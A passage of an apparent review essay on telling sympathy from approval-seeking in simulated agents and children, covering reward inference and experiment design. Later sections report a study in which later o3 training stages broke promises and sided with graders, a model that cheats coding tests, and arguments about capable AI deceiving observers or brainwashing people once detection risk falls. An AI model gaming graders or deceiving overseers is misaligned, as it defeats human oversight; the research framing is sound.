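Variation between seeds can also make rewards hard to tell apart in larger models. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. The model scored 0.536 before this training, 0.520 after training with a reward for correct decisions, and 0.549 with a bonus for decisions that depended on its written reasoning added to that reward. Scores varied enough between seeds that Mendi and Bent treated the three as indistinguishable.

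### Sharing food in a simulated cage

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents with different social rewards and compared their behaviour. Their first task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step between eating it and passing it to a Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy has a 10% chance of falling to Low at each step, and it then stays Low until the agent gets food.

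The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive D, which measures how far its energy is from the ideal:

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1}).

D is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low, and β sets the scale. For a perfect planner with the study's discount of 0.99, potential shaping makes this reward equivalent to a penalty of 0.01βD at every step. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man coupled the Possessor's drive to its Partner's:

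D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.

They trained 20 agents in each condition.

| Condition | Possessor sees Partner's energy | Partner's energy affects Possessor's reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, whatever the Partner's need |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food selectively when the Partner is Low |

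Without the coupling, seeing the Partner's need did not lead the Possessor to help. Episodes ended early if either agent stayed Low for ten steps. This rule cannot explain the difference between the four conditions because it applied in all of them, though it might have given the Possessor a selfish reason to keep its Partner fed.

The affective and full agents have the same reward function but behave differently because only the full agents can see when food is needed. An observer who saw the affective agents pass food to a Partner with High energy might think that they liked giving. Letting the agents see when food is needed distinguishes coupling from a liking for giving, because coupled agents should then stop giving when there is no need, while agents that like giving should continue.

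Yoshida and Man did not train any agents with a fixed bonus for giving, but the task is simple enough to work out what a perfect planner with such a bonus would do. The Possessor loses reward by going hungry but recovers nearly all of it when it next eats, so a bonus of just over 0.003β per pass is enough to make it pass whenever its own energy is High. The table compares this planner with two that have the coupled reward.

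| Reward | Share of steps on which Possessor passes | Passes when Partner is High | Passes when Partner is Low | Share of steps on which Partner is Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled, Partner's energy hidden | 50% | 47% | 100% | 5% |
| Coupled, Partner's energy visible | 9% | 0% | 100% | 9% |
| Small fixed bonus for giving | 91% | 91% | 100% | 1% |

The three planners differ in how often they pass food to a Partner that does not need it. Episode length, the study's main measure of performance, does not distinguish them because all three keep the Partner alive. Their response to a Partner in need does not distinguish them either. The Partner becomes Low only on a step when the Possessor eats, and all three planners pass food on the next step. The planner that cannot see its Partner's energy does so because it alternates between eating and passing.

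Yoshida and Man found that full agents passed food to a Low Partner more often than affective agents did. In the calculation, the full planner also makes more of these passes than the affective one, 91 per 1,000 steps against 50, but only because it sees its Partner's energy and waits until the Partner is Low. A better test would place each trained Possessor beside a Partner that the experimenter keeps at High.

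If full agents passed that test, a fixed bonus would no longer plausibly explain their behaviour. A bonus for feeding only a hungry Partner still would, and an approval drive that responds to a fed Partner's pleased face would be one such bonus. The study shows that coupling is enough to make these agents give according to need. It had no audience to remove, so it doesn't show that approval would fail to produce the same behaviour.

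### Reading need from a face

The two other tasks required more complex behaviour, and again only coupled agents helped. In a corridor with five positions, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a Partner trapped at the other. On an open field, both agents could move until an accident or hunger immobilised one of them, and the other then had to bring it food.

Yoshida and Man also replaced direct access to the Partner's energy with an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from the energy level. Both agents had the same network. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its expressions, then applied the same inference to its Partner's expressions. This resembles Byrnes's proposal that predictors trained on one's own feelings also interpret other people's. In the corridor, pairs with an affective Possessor survived an average of 2,147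 steps, compared with about 350 for the cognitive agents.

When Yoshida and Man left the part that reads expressions untrained, affective pairs still survived for 1,628 steps on average, with wide variation between runs. They had not expected this and did not establish the cause. An agent that misreads its Partner but still keeps it alive may be feeding it indiscriminately, so survival alone is weak evidence that an agent responds to need. A Partner that looks contented but has low energy would test this more directly.

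### Disconnecting the partner's signal

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the four conditions with a hand-written controller that plans its actions and does not learn. Without coupling, the partner's energy did not affect the score the controller used to choose its actions, so seeing that energy could not change its behavior. With coupling, the controller fetched food and carried it past a hazard to its partner. Sanyal ran each condition with 64 seeds, but the tasks contain no chance events, so the results were identical and each condition's 64 runs amount to one observation.

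Sanyal also ran a control in which the controller sometimes received an incorrect signal of its partner's energy, and in those runs it stopped helping. A fixed bonus for giving would have kept the controller giving, because the bonus does not depend on the signal. The same control needs more care in a learning agent, because an agent with a fixed policy does not respond to a change in its reward. The experimenter would have to let the agent keep learning with the incorrect signal, or train new agents with that signal from the start.

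The controller helped at every coupling strength tested from 0.25 to 1 when agents used little energy, but it never helped when they used more, even at a strength of 1. An experimenter who had tested only the higher energy use would have wrongly concluded that the drive was absent.

### Raising the cost of helping

Yoshida, Man and Sanyal compared agents whose rewards they had written themselves. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, made an early attempt at a test that would reveal motives from behaviour alone, in people as well as machines. They give the example of a charity volunteer who may care about the charity or may want to impress a date. Their proposal is to measure how quickly people or agents stop helping as the cost rises. One agent behaves more morally than another if it meets two criteria:

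1. Its morally relevant behaviour, such as helping, is less sensitive to cost.
2. Its morally neutral behaviour still adapts to cost.

The second criterion is there to catch agents that ignore costs of every kind.

In the experiment, a tall agent and a short agent lived among trees and shrubs with red and yellow fruit. The tall agent could reach all the fruit and eat both colours, but could not tell the colours apart. The short agent could digest only yellow fruit and could not reach the fruit on the trees. Mao and colleagues counted an act of helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

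A desert between the red and yellow fruit made helping costly, because the tall agent could not eat while crossing it. The agents trained with deserts of 0 to 15 squares, and the tests went up to 20. The tall agent's reward also contained a penalty for being better off than its partner:

r′ = r_tall − β × max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0),

where r̃ is a running total of an agent's rewards that fades by 2.5% per step. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert grew, the agent with the largest β consistently helped more than the one with the middle value, and the agent with the smallest β stopped helping altogether.

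The three agents differed only on the first criterion, and Mao and colleagues did not run the neutral task that would have measured the second criterion. Because an agent that kept helping might simply have been inflexible, they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition.

The ranking could have other explanations. Each value of β had only one tall agent, so differences between seeds could have contributed. The tall agent could see only nine squares ahead, so across a wide desert it may not have detected that its partner needed help. The penalty also gives the tall agent an incentive to eat less. If it is already ahead and stays ahead, each extra fruit adds a penalty that totals 40β times the fruit's value before discounting, which is ten times its value even at the smallest β. Time spent in the desert may therefore have reduced its reward less than intended.

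A larger β also makes the same drive stronger, so the experiment measured how strong a motive was, not which motive it was. Mao and colleagues point out that one could assign the volunteer's date to work elsewhere, which would test the effect of an audience, but their simulation varied only the cost.

### When the caregiver leaves

Removing the audience is less decisive if agents can learn to reward themselves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated a learner whose caregiver rewards it for good behaviour and later leaves. The learner trains a second network to predict the caregiver's reward, and uses the predictions as a reward when it is alone:

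U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i.

R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the internal prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise.

In one task, a boulder that the learner could move blocked another agent's path to a goal. The caregiver rewarded the learner whenever the other agent reached the goal, then left after 2,400 episodes. Learners without the internal network soon unlearned the behaviour, while those with the network kept helping in new layouts. These results are averages over ten seeds.

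The learner in this task starts with no concern for the other agent. Its only social reward is a simple kind of approval from the caregiver, yet it ends up helping even when nobody is there to approve. Helping in private therefore does not show that an agent has an innate sympathy drive. Byrnes's idea of an imagined audience leads to a similar prediction through a different mechanism.

An internal reward can also be a poor copy of the caregiver's. In a simpler task, where the caregiver rewarded the learner for reaching a green square, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal network on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the learner reached the square less often even as its internal reward rose, and it learned to move in loops that the faulty network scored highly. Such odd behaviour could help identify an internalised reward, because there is no reason to expect a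 copying error to match another agent's needs.

What a test without an audience shows also depends on whether the agent keeps learning. If the experimenter freezes the agent's policy on the day the caregiver leaves, the test shows what the agent has learned. A learner without the internal network keeps helping because its habit can't change. If learning continues, the test shows which rewards the agent still gets. That learner's helping fades, while a sympathetic agent or one with an accurate internal reward keeps helping.

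### A protocol for sympathy against approval

An experimenter who wants to know whether sympathy or approval better explains children's helping can begin by training one set of simulated agents on each drive. All the agents should use the same learning algorithm and go through the same rooms in the same order. Some rooms should be watched and others hidden, and the partners should be stuck in some and free in others. Every agent should also receive the same information, including whether its partner can see it, even though a sympathy drive doesn't use that fact.

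Reveron-Fonseca's experiment shows why equal information matters. An agent with a memory beat an agent without one by 25 percentage points. Much of this advantage came from keeping track of time, which helped because episodes had a time limit and the reward shrank with time. When Reveron-Fonseca made the agent without a memory as large as the other and told it the time, the gap on new maps fell to 3.3 points. Extra size without the time made no measurable difference. Similarly, if only the approval-driven helpers could tell when they had an audience, the experimenter might mistake the effect of that information for the effect of a drive.

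The number of seeds depends on the size of the difference and the spread between agents. For a test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the number of pairs is about

n = 7.85 × V / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference within a pair. In the earlier example with ten trials in each room, each agent's measured drop has a standard deviation of 30 points, so V is 1,800 if agents in a pair are no more alike than others. Nine pairs are enough to detect a difference of 40 points, but a difference of 10 points would take 142. The experimenter can estimate the spread from a small pilot and then fix the number of seeds before the main run.

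The next step is to check that the agents are equally competent. Each agent can be tested on opening the same kind of door to get food for itself, at several levels of effort. This also measures sensitivity to effort in neutral behaviour, which Mao and colleagues left out. If some agents perform poorly, training all of them for longer is better than discarding the poor ones. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers commonly exclude animals that perform badly, partly because they know of genes that cause poor performance, but that reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify excluding agents.

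The main test varies audience and need together. The price of opening the door should be higher than an imagined audience could repay, and a partner that is already free should gain nothing when the helper works the latch. The candidates then make these predictions:

| Candidate drive | Stuck partner, watched | Stuck partner, hidden | Free partner, watched | Free partner, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
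| Sympathy | Works latch | Works latch | Rests | Rests |
| Approval | Works latch | Rests | Rests | Rests |
| Approval with an accurate internalised reward | Works latch | Works latch | Rests | Rests |
| Fixed bonus for working the latch | Works latch | Works latch | Works latch | Works latch |

These predictions are for ideal agents, so the experimenter should replace them with the rates that the trained agents produce. Each agent contributes one helping rate per column.

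Before looking at any children, the experimenter checks model recovery by running the planned analysis on new agents with known drives. It is important to use new seeds, because an analysis tuned to one set of agents may have learned their quirks. Leaving out the fixed bonus, which the free partner exposes, and using the spread assumed earlier, groups of ten agents with ten trials in each room would give roughly this confusion table:

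| True drive | Analysis picks sympathy | Analysis picks approval | Analysis picks internalised approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Approval | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Internalised approval | 49% | 2% | 49% |

The analysis nearly always identifies ordinary approval, but it cannot distinguish sympathy from internalised approval. With simulated agents, the experimenter can solve this by raising another group without any caregiver. Agents with a sympathy drive would still learn to help, but agents with an approval drive would not, because they would have no approval to internalise.

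Nobody can raise children that way, but an experimenter can praise a child for a harmless and useless act, such as moving a block that is in nobody's way, and then leave the room. Sympathy gives the child no reason to continue. Simulated agents can show how long habit alone would keep the act going, and a child who continues for longer has probably internalised some of the praise. This test measures how readily the child internalises approval, but not how much of the child's ordinary helping began as internalised approval.

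The experimenter should compare the agents with children only when the confusion table is good enough, using the same combinations of audience and need and counting each child as one observation. The analysis should be final by then. Reveron-Fonseca kept 64 new maps sealed until the analysis was fixed, and the software would not open them again with a different analysis. The experimenter can seal the children's data in the same way, so that nobody adjusts a drive's strength or the rule for choosing between drives after seeing what the children did.

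## Could a belief, a planning flaw or an unlisted drive explain the same behaviour?

An experimenter who opens the sealed data and finds that children help in secret can explain the help only by the drives listed in the analysis. The analysis also assumes that each child knows what the lever does and plans sensibly. If the list is incomplete or either assumption is false, a problem statisticians call misspecification, the experimenter may credit the behaviour to the wrong reward.

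### Three ways to imitate a drive

A belief can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the sympathetic helper doubts that the concealed lever is connected to the door. Pulling it lowers the helper's reward by 2 but prevents a loss of 9 if it works, so the helper rests if it thinks the chance of that is below 2 in 9, or about 22%. It then helps in the open room and rests in the hidden one, just as an approval-driven helper would. An approval-driven helper can also look sympathetic, because it pulls the lever in the hidden room if it thinks the odds are slightly better than even that the partner will see who did it.

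A planning flaw can produce the same pattern. Suppose that helping reduces the sympathetic helper's reward by 1.5 and that the helper considers only the next two steps. Opening the door spares the partner both steps, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the helper opens it. If the concealed lever takes one step longer to release the partner, pulling it is worth only 0.81 within those two steps, so the helper rests. A helper that looked further ahead would value pulling the lever at 8.1 and would pull it.

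Suppose the unlisted drive is a dislike of noise, and stuck partners bang on the door. The helper then works the latch whenever its partner is stuck, whether or not anyone is watching, and rests when the partner is free. Sympathy predicts the same behaviour in the protocol that varied audience and need.

### Two models of the same patients

An observer who knows an agent's reward may still be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much the observer can still predict. They assume that the agent has an internal model of causes and effects and takes the action this model rates best. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

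Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and wants patients to recover. Patients come in five equally common types, which the AI cannot tell apart. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. The table shows which treatments lead to recovery and what two possible internal models predict for patients on the drug.

| Patient type | Blood pressure before the drug | Recovers before the drug | Recovers on the drug, model A | Recovers on the drug, model B |
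|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | With treatment 1 | With treatment 1 | With treatment 1 |
| 2 | Poor | With treatment 1 | With neither | With treatment 0 |
| 3 | Poor | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 | With treatment 0 |
| 4 | Good | With either | With either | With either |
| 5 | Poor | With neither | With treatment 1 | With treatment 0 |
| **Recovery rate, treatment 0** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
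| **Recovery rate, treatment 1** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Before the drug, an AI with either model prefers treatment 1. Once everyone takes the drug, an AI with model A keeps using treatment 1, but an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. An observer who saw the switch might conclude that the AI had stopped caring about recovery, although its goal is the same under both models.

The models can differ because only types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, had good blood pressure before the drug. Treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 across the whole population. Nobody has observed the other 60% when their blood pressure was good. Their results could shift the lead by up to 0.6 in either direction, so it could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and his co-authors express this as two worst cases, −0.4 for treatment 1 against treatment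 0 and −0.8 for the reverse. Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

An observer can rule out an action when its best case is worse than another action's worst case. For treatment 0, this means

P₁(good, recovers) > P₀(good, recovers) + P₀(poor),

where P₁ and P₀ are shares of all patients under treatments 1 and 0 before the drug. The left side counts only the recoveries already seen with good blood pressure, and the right side supposes that treatment 0 will cure everyone else. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. If more than two thirds of patients had started with good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. Whenever it fails for every alternative to an action, some model that fits all the observations still recommends that action.

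For the helper, this suggests that observations from ordinary life predict behaviour in a secret room well only if ordinary life already included plenty of secrecy. Observations from several environments narrow the bounds, particularly if experimenters have set some of the relevant conditions. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

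Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the true frequencies by up to 0.1, the worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The AI may also have adopted its own idea of recovery, which is a mild form of unlisted drive. If that idea agrees with at least 90% of real recoveries, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. If it has no known connection to real recovery, both are −1, and the observations provide no information about what the AI will do.

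An experimenter can remove some of this uncertainty in advance. If the helper first uses the concealed lever to get food for itself, it learns that the lever works. Beliefs about an audience are harder to control, because a child may not trust an adult who promises that nobody is watching.

### Motives and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that planning flaws create a deeper problem. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and many pairs produce the same one. Four pairs that fit a helper who always frees its partner are:

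- a penalty for each step the partner is stuck, with a planner that maximises reward
- a bonus for each step the partner is stuck, with a planner that minimises reward
- no reward at all, with a planner that outputs this policy whatever the reward
- a reward of 1 for whichever action the policy takes, with a planner that looks only at the immediate reward

Testing in more environments does not help to distinguish between pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same policy, because a policy already covers every situation the agent could meet. Amin and Singh could remove nearly all ambiguity about the reward by experiment only because they assumed that the agent plans perfectly.

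Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for a pair that fits the policy can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Adding "no reward, and always output this policy" to that shortest program takes only a few more lines, so this empty explanation is among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a kind helper from a cruel one that is perfectly incompetent.

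Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is probably longer than the empty one, because it has to specify every bias and its size. A full account of human planning would have to include details like those found in one experiment, where the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and did so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about length as a conjecture and support it with the variety of human opinions about what is rational. The whole argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

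*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that acting cautiously cannot protect a machine that knows nothing about how the observed reward relates to the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this theorem to a machine that tries to serve a person of unknown rationality. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have.

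### Looking inside the agent

In a single poker hand, opposite rewards can lead to the same action if the player's beliefs also differ. Suppose Alice has a full house and Bob, who could beat her only with four tens, has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens.

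Armstrong and Mindermann point out that Alice's algorithm could show which explanation is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The programmer of a simulated helper can sometimes check this way, if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. Nobody can check a child this way, because there is no labelled program to inspect.

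An experimenter could also show Alice Bob's cards and see whether she still calls. The experimenter would then know what she believes about his hand, but would still have to assume that she acts to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot supply them. They do not think inference is hopeless, since people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

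### What extra assumptions buy

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well a demonstrator's biases can be learned with a few assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small mazes. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged the chance of slipping or discounted hyperbolically. Half of them also chose noisily. A neural network learned the demonstrator's way of planning from 8,000 demonstrations, on the assumption that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes.

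That assumption does not exclude the reversed pair, so the researchers added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the true reward for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. In the other, they gave it none of the rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner. They then computed the best plan for each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

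The average was about 90% with some known rewards, 86% with the near-optimal starting point, and 3% with neither. Assuming a fixed kind of planner instead gave 80% if the assumed planner was noisy and 67% if it was perfect. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. When the program treated a merely noisy demonstrator as perfect, the inferred reward earned only 8.5%.

Learning the planner also made the recovered reward worse, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planner recovered a reward worth 98% of the maximum, while the best learned planners reached 87% to 89%. An experimenter who knows which bias is present should therefore use that knowledge.

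Food is a known reward for the helper. If a hungry helper stops working for food that arrives one step later, it probably plans only a short way ahead, so its refusal to pull the slow lever is weak evidence against sympathy. This inference assumes the helper plans the same way for food as for its partner. Shah and colleagues consider that kind of assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

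### How an optimised design misses the true drive

An optimised design selects rooms where the listed hypotheses disagree, but an unlisted drive may reveal itself only in a room where they agree.

Suppose the helper dislikes noise, but the list of hypotheses contains only sympathy and approval. In the secret test described earlier, the partner bangs on the door, so this helper helps on 80% of trials, just as a sympathetic one would. After six trials, the expected odds favour sympathy by about 147 to 1.

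A room with a quiet partner in plain view would expose the mistake. The noise-averse helper might help on 10% of trials there, while both listed drives predict 90%. Because both listed drives predict the same rate, the room scores 0 bits and the program never selects it. Further secret trials only increase the probability assigned to the wrong answer. A less efficient design that varied partners arbitrarily might have included a quiet one.

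### Checks for a missing drive

A predictive check tests whether the winning hypothesis can reproduce the data. The experimenter simulates many datasets from the hypothesis and compares them with the real one, preferably on features that were not used to select it. In the noisy room, the sympathy hypothesis passes this check because it predicts helping on five trials out of six. It can fail only if some partners were quiet and the experimenter recorded which ones.

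Good predictions do not guarantee the right reward either. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls and tested how well each method then predicted the demonstrator's actions. The table gives their results for the perfect demonstrator.

| Method | Value of the inferred reward, % of maximum | Actions predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98% | 26% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 62% |
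| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 89% | 64% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 3% | 72% |

The method that predicted best had found an almost worthless reward, while the best reward came from the method with the least accurate predictions. High accuracy is difficult in these mazes because several actions are often equally good. Even so, choosing a method by its predictions would have meant picking the worst one for learning what the demonstrator wanted. A flexible planner can fit behaviour without the right reward, so a predictive check is safer when the planner is known or tightly constrained.

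A second remedy is to add a residual hypothesis, "something else". Suppose it starts with a probability of 5% and makes every helping rate equally likely in each room. The secret test still scores highest at first, with 0.26 bits. After the helper helps on five of six secret trials, sympathy has a probability of 96% and "something else" just under 4%. Another secret trial is now worth 0.005 bits, while a trial with the quiet partner is worth 0.025, so the program switches rooms. Three refusals in a row with the quiet partner would raise the probability of "something else" to about 90%.

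The residual hypothesis does not name the missing drive, so the experimenter still has to think of it and design a test for it. Its starting probability and its range of predictions are also arbitrary. It can also raise false alarms. If a sympathetic helper helps on 60% of secret trials instead of the predicted 80%, enough data will favour the residual hypothesis even though sympathy is on the list of drives. Allowing for drives of different strengths reduces this risk but makes each test less informative.

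The experimenter can also reserve some trials for rooms drawn at random. If every fifth trial is random and adds nothing to the main comparison, an experiment that otherwise needs 20 trials will need 25. If one room in ten has a quiet partner, five random trials have a 41% chance of including at least one such room. They have no chance if the collection has no such room, so random trials work best with a varied collection, in which noise, company and effort all change independently of the listed drives.

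### Changing beliefs on purpose

Experimenters can also use beliefs to tell rival explanations apart. Cialdini's group changed what people believed about their own moods and watched whether they still helped. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used beliefs to separate two explanations of good behaviour in language models. A model may do what its users or developers want, or it may do whatever it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its work) to reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

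The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that presented a claim as fact. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been easier, but a model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. The documents described only what graders, users and others preferred, and never showed a model acting on those preferences, because the trained model could then have copied that behaviour.

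Changing one belief alone could not identify whom a model was trying to please, because behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the belief was about. If a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts to use more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When they gave it documents about a fictional European law that required list comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and used them.

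Their solution was to train two copies of each model on opposed pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style and users prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. If the rate of the style is R₁ in the first copy and R₂ in the second, the score is

log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive score means the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds instead of percentages matters when a rate is close to 0 or 100% and has little room to move.

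The same approach could separate a desire for approval from sympathy. Telling a helper that its partner will be grateful for a rescue also suggests that the partner is unhappy, so more helping would fit either drive. An experimenter could instead tell one group of helpers that the partner is content in the room but will thank whoever opens the door, and tell another group that the partner is miserable but will resent being rescued. Helpers driven by approval should help more in the first group, and those driven by sympathy should help more in the second.

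### Recovering known loyalties

The researchers first checked model recovery, using three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided very slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its loyalty least well. That is plausible, and this version did score closer to users than the original model did. But in practice a model's true loyalty would be unknown, and the same result would look like evidence that it preferred the grader.

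They then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that targeted only capability, with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, leadership or European law. Their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

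Another experiment gave the model a reason to lie. The model could finish its task only by using a certain editing tool, but to get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy believed the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
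|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's honesty thus depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests, and the method also distinguished this version from the original. On short tasks, beliefs about the grader changed the cheating version's use of list comprehensions by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

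### Other explanations for the change

Later models might shift towards the grader simply because they remember the documents better, since they mentioned the planted preferences more often in their written reasoning. The shift remained when the researchers kept only the responses that recalled these preferences correctly. However, on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early model's responses, so the comparison rests on little data. The shift also appeared among responses of similar length, so longer reasoning did not explain it.

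Another possibility is that better programmers associate code with graders more than with users, without caring more about the grader's approval. A test in which the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide would check this, but the researchers have not run one.

Like a list of drives, the list of authorities may be incomplete. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they left out, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because the model might not have absorbed the beliefs or might not have recalled them during the task. The training can also change more than the intended belief. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its previous level, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

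The rise across training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short tasks. It is good evidence that this model's behaviour came to depend more on the grader, but it doesn't show the motive. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained would both act on a new belief about what the grader rewards. To tell them apart, an experimenter would also have to change what the model believes will happen after a bad score.

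## What if the hypotheses part only at a scale or capability that cannot be simulated?

Changing an agent's beliefs or surroundings can reveal a motive only if the agent is able to act on it. Two reward functions may rank the same action highest among the agent's current options, but rank different actions highest once the agent becomes more capable or gains more power. Until then, no test of its choices will distinguish the two functions, however well designed.

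### A threshold that depends on skill

Suppose an agent can either help an observer or manipulate the observer into admiring it. Helping earns 1 unit of approval. Manipulation takes 2 units of effort and earns 10 units of approval if it works, which happens with probability p. An approval-driven agent expects a net 10p − 2 from manipulation, which exceeds the 1 it gets from helping only when p is above 0.3. A sympathetic agent gets nothing from admiration, so it always helps.

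A clumsy agent that fools the observer one time in ten has an expected reward of −1 from trying, so it helps too, whatever its drive. As long as p, the chance of fooling the observer, stays below 0.3, both agents will help in every room the experimenter tries. Since p depends largely on the agent's skill, a room that fails to separate the two agents may separate them if they are more skilled.

The concealed lever would still tell these two drives apart, and the experimenter could then calculate that the approval-driven agent will switch at 0.3. This method can't separate two versions of the approval drive, one that values admiration however it arises and one that values it only from someone who knows the facts. Both versions pull the lever in view of the partner and rest in hiding, so they differ only when the agent can deceive the observer. Villin and colleagues' bound includes an error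 term that more demonstrations in the listed environments cannot remove, and here the missing environment is one where the agent deceives the observer, which it is not capable enough to do.

A falling risk of detection has the same effect as a rising chance of success. If a lie gains 1 unit of reward and getting caught loses 100, an agent that only fears getting caught tells the truth at a 5% risk of detection, and so does an agent that loses 2 units for lying itself. Once the risk drops below 1%, the first agent lies, but the second never does.

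### Byrnes's debate about extreme power

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes uses a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist to consider which kind of honesty Approval Reward would produce in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

The pessimist thinks that good behaviour learned from approval depends on the chance of getting caught. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans that were practically impossible to catch, so the thought of being caught would no longer restrain it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people and then modify their brains to feel more adulation than anyone can now. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among agents of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another.

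The optimist replies that Approval Reward also leads to pride, which doesn't have to aim at any future result. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, but this gives them no reason to brainwash the character. The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real people, and that both isolation and unchecked power warp people's judgment. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One ruler is weak evidence, especially since Byrnes grants that Lee's power was not absolute.

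Byrnes finds a better argument in his own reactions. He worries about getting caught in a lie even by people who would hardly mind, but disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him barely bothers him if he is sure he is right. If fear of disapproval were behind these reactions, he would expect the opposite in both cases, so he concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest and correct.

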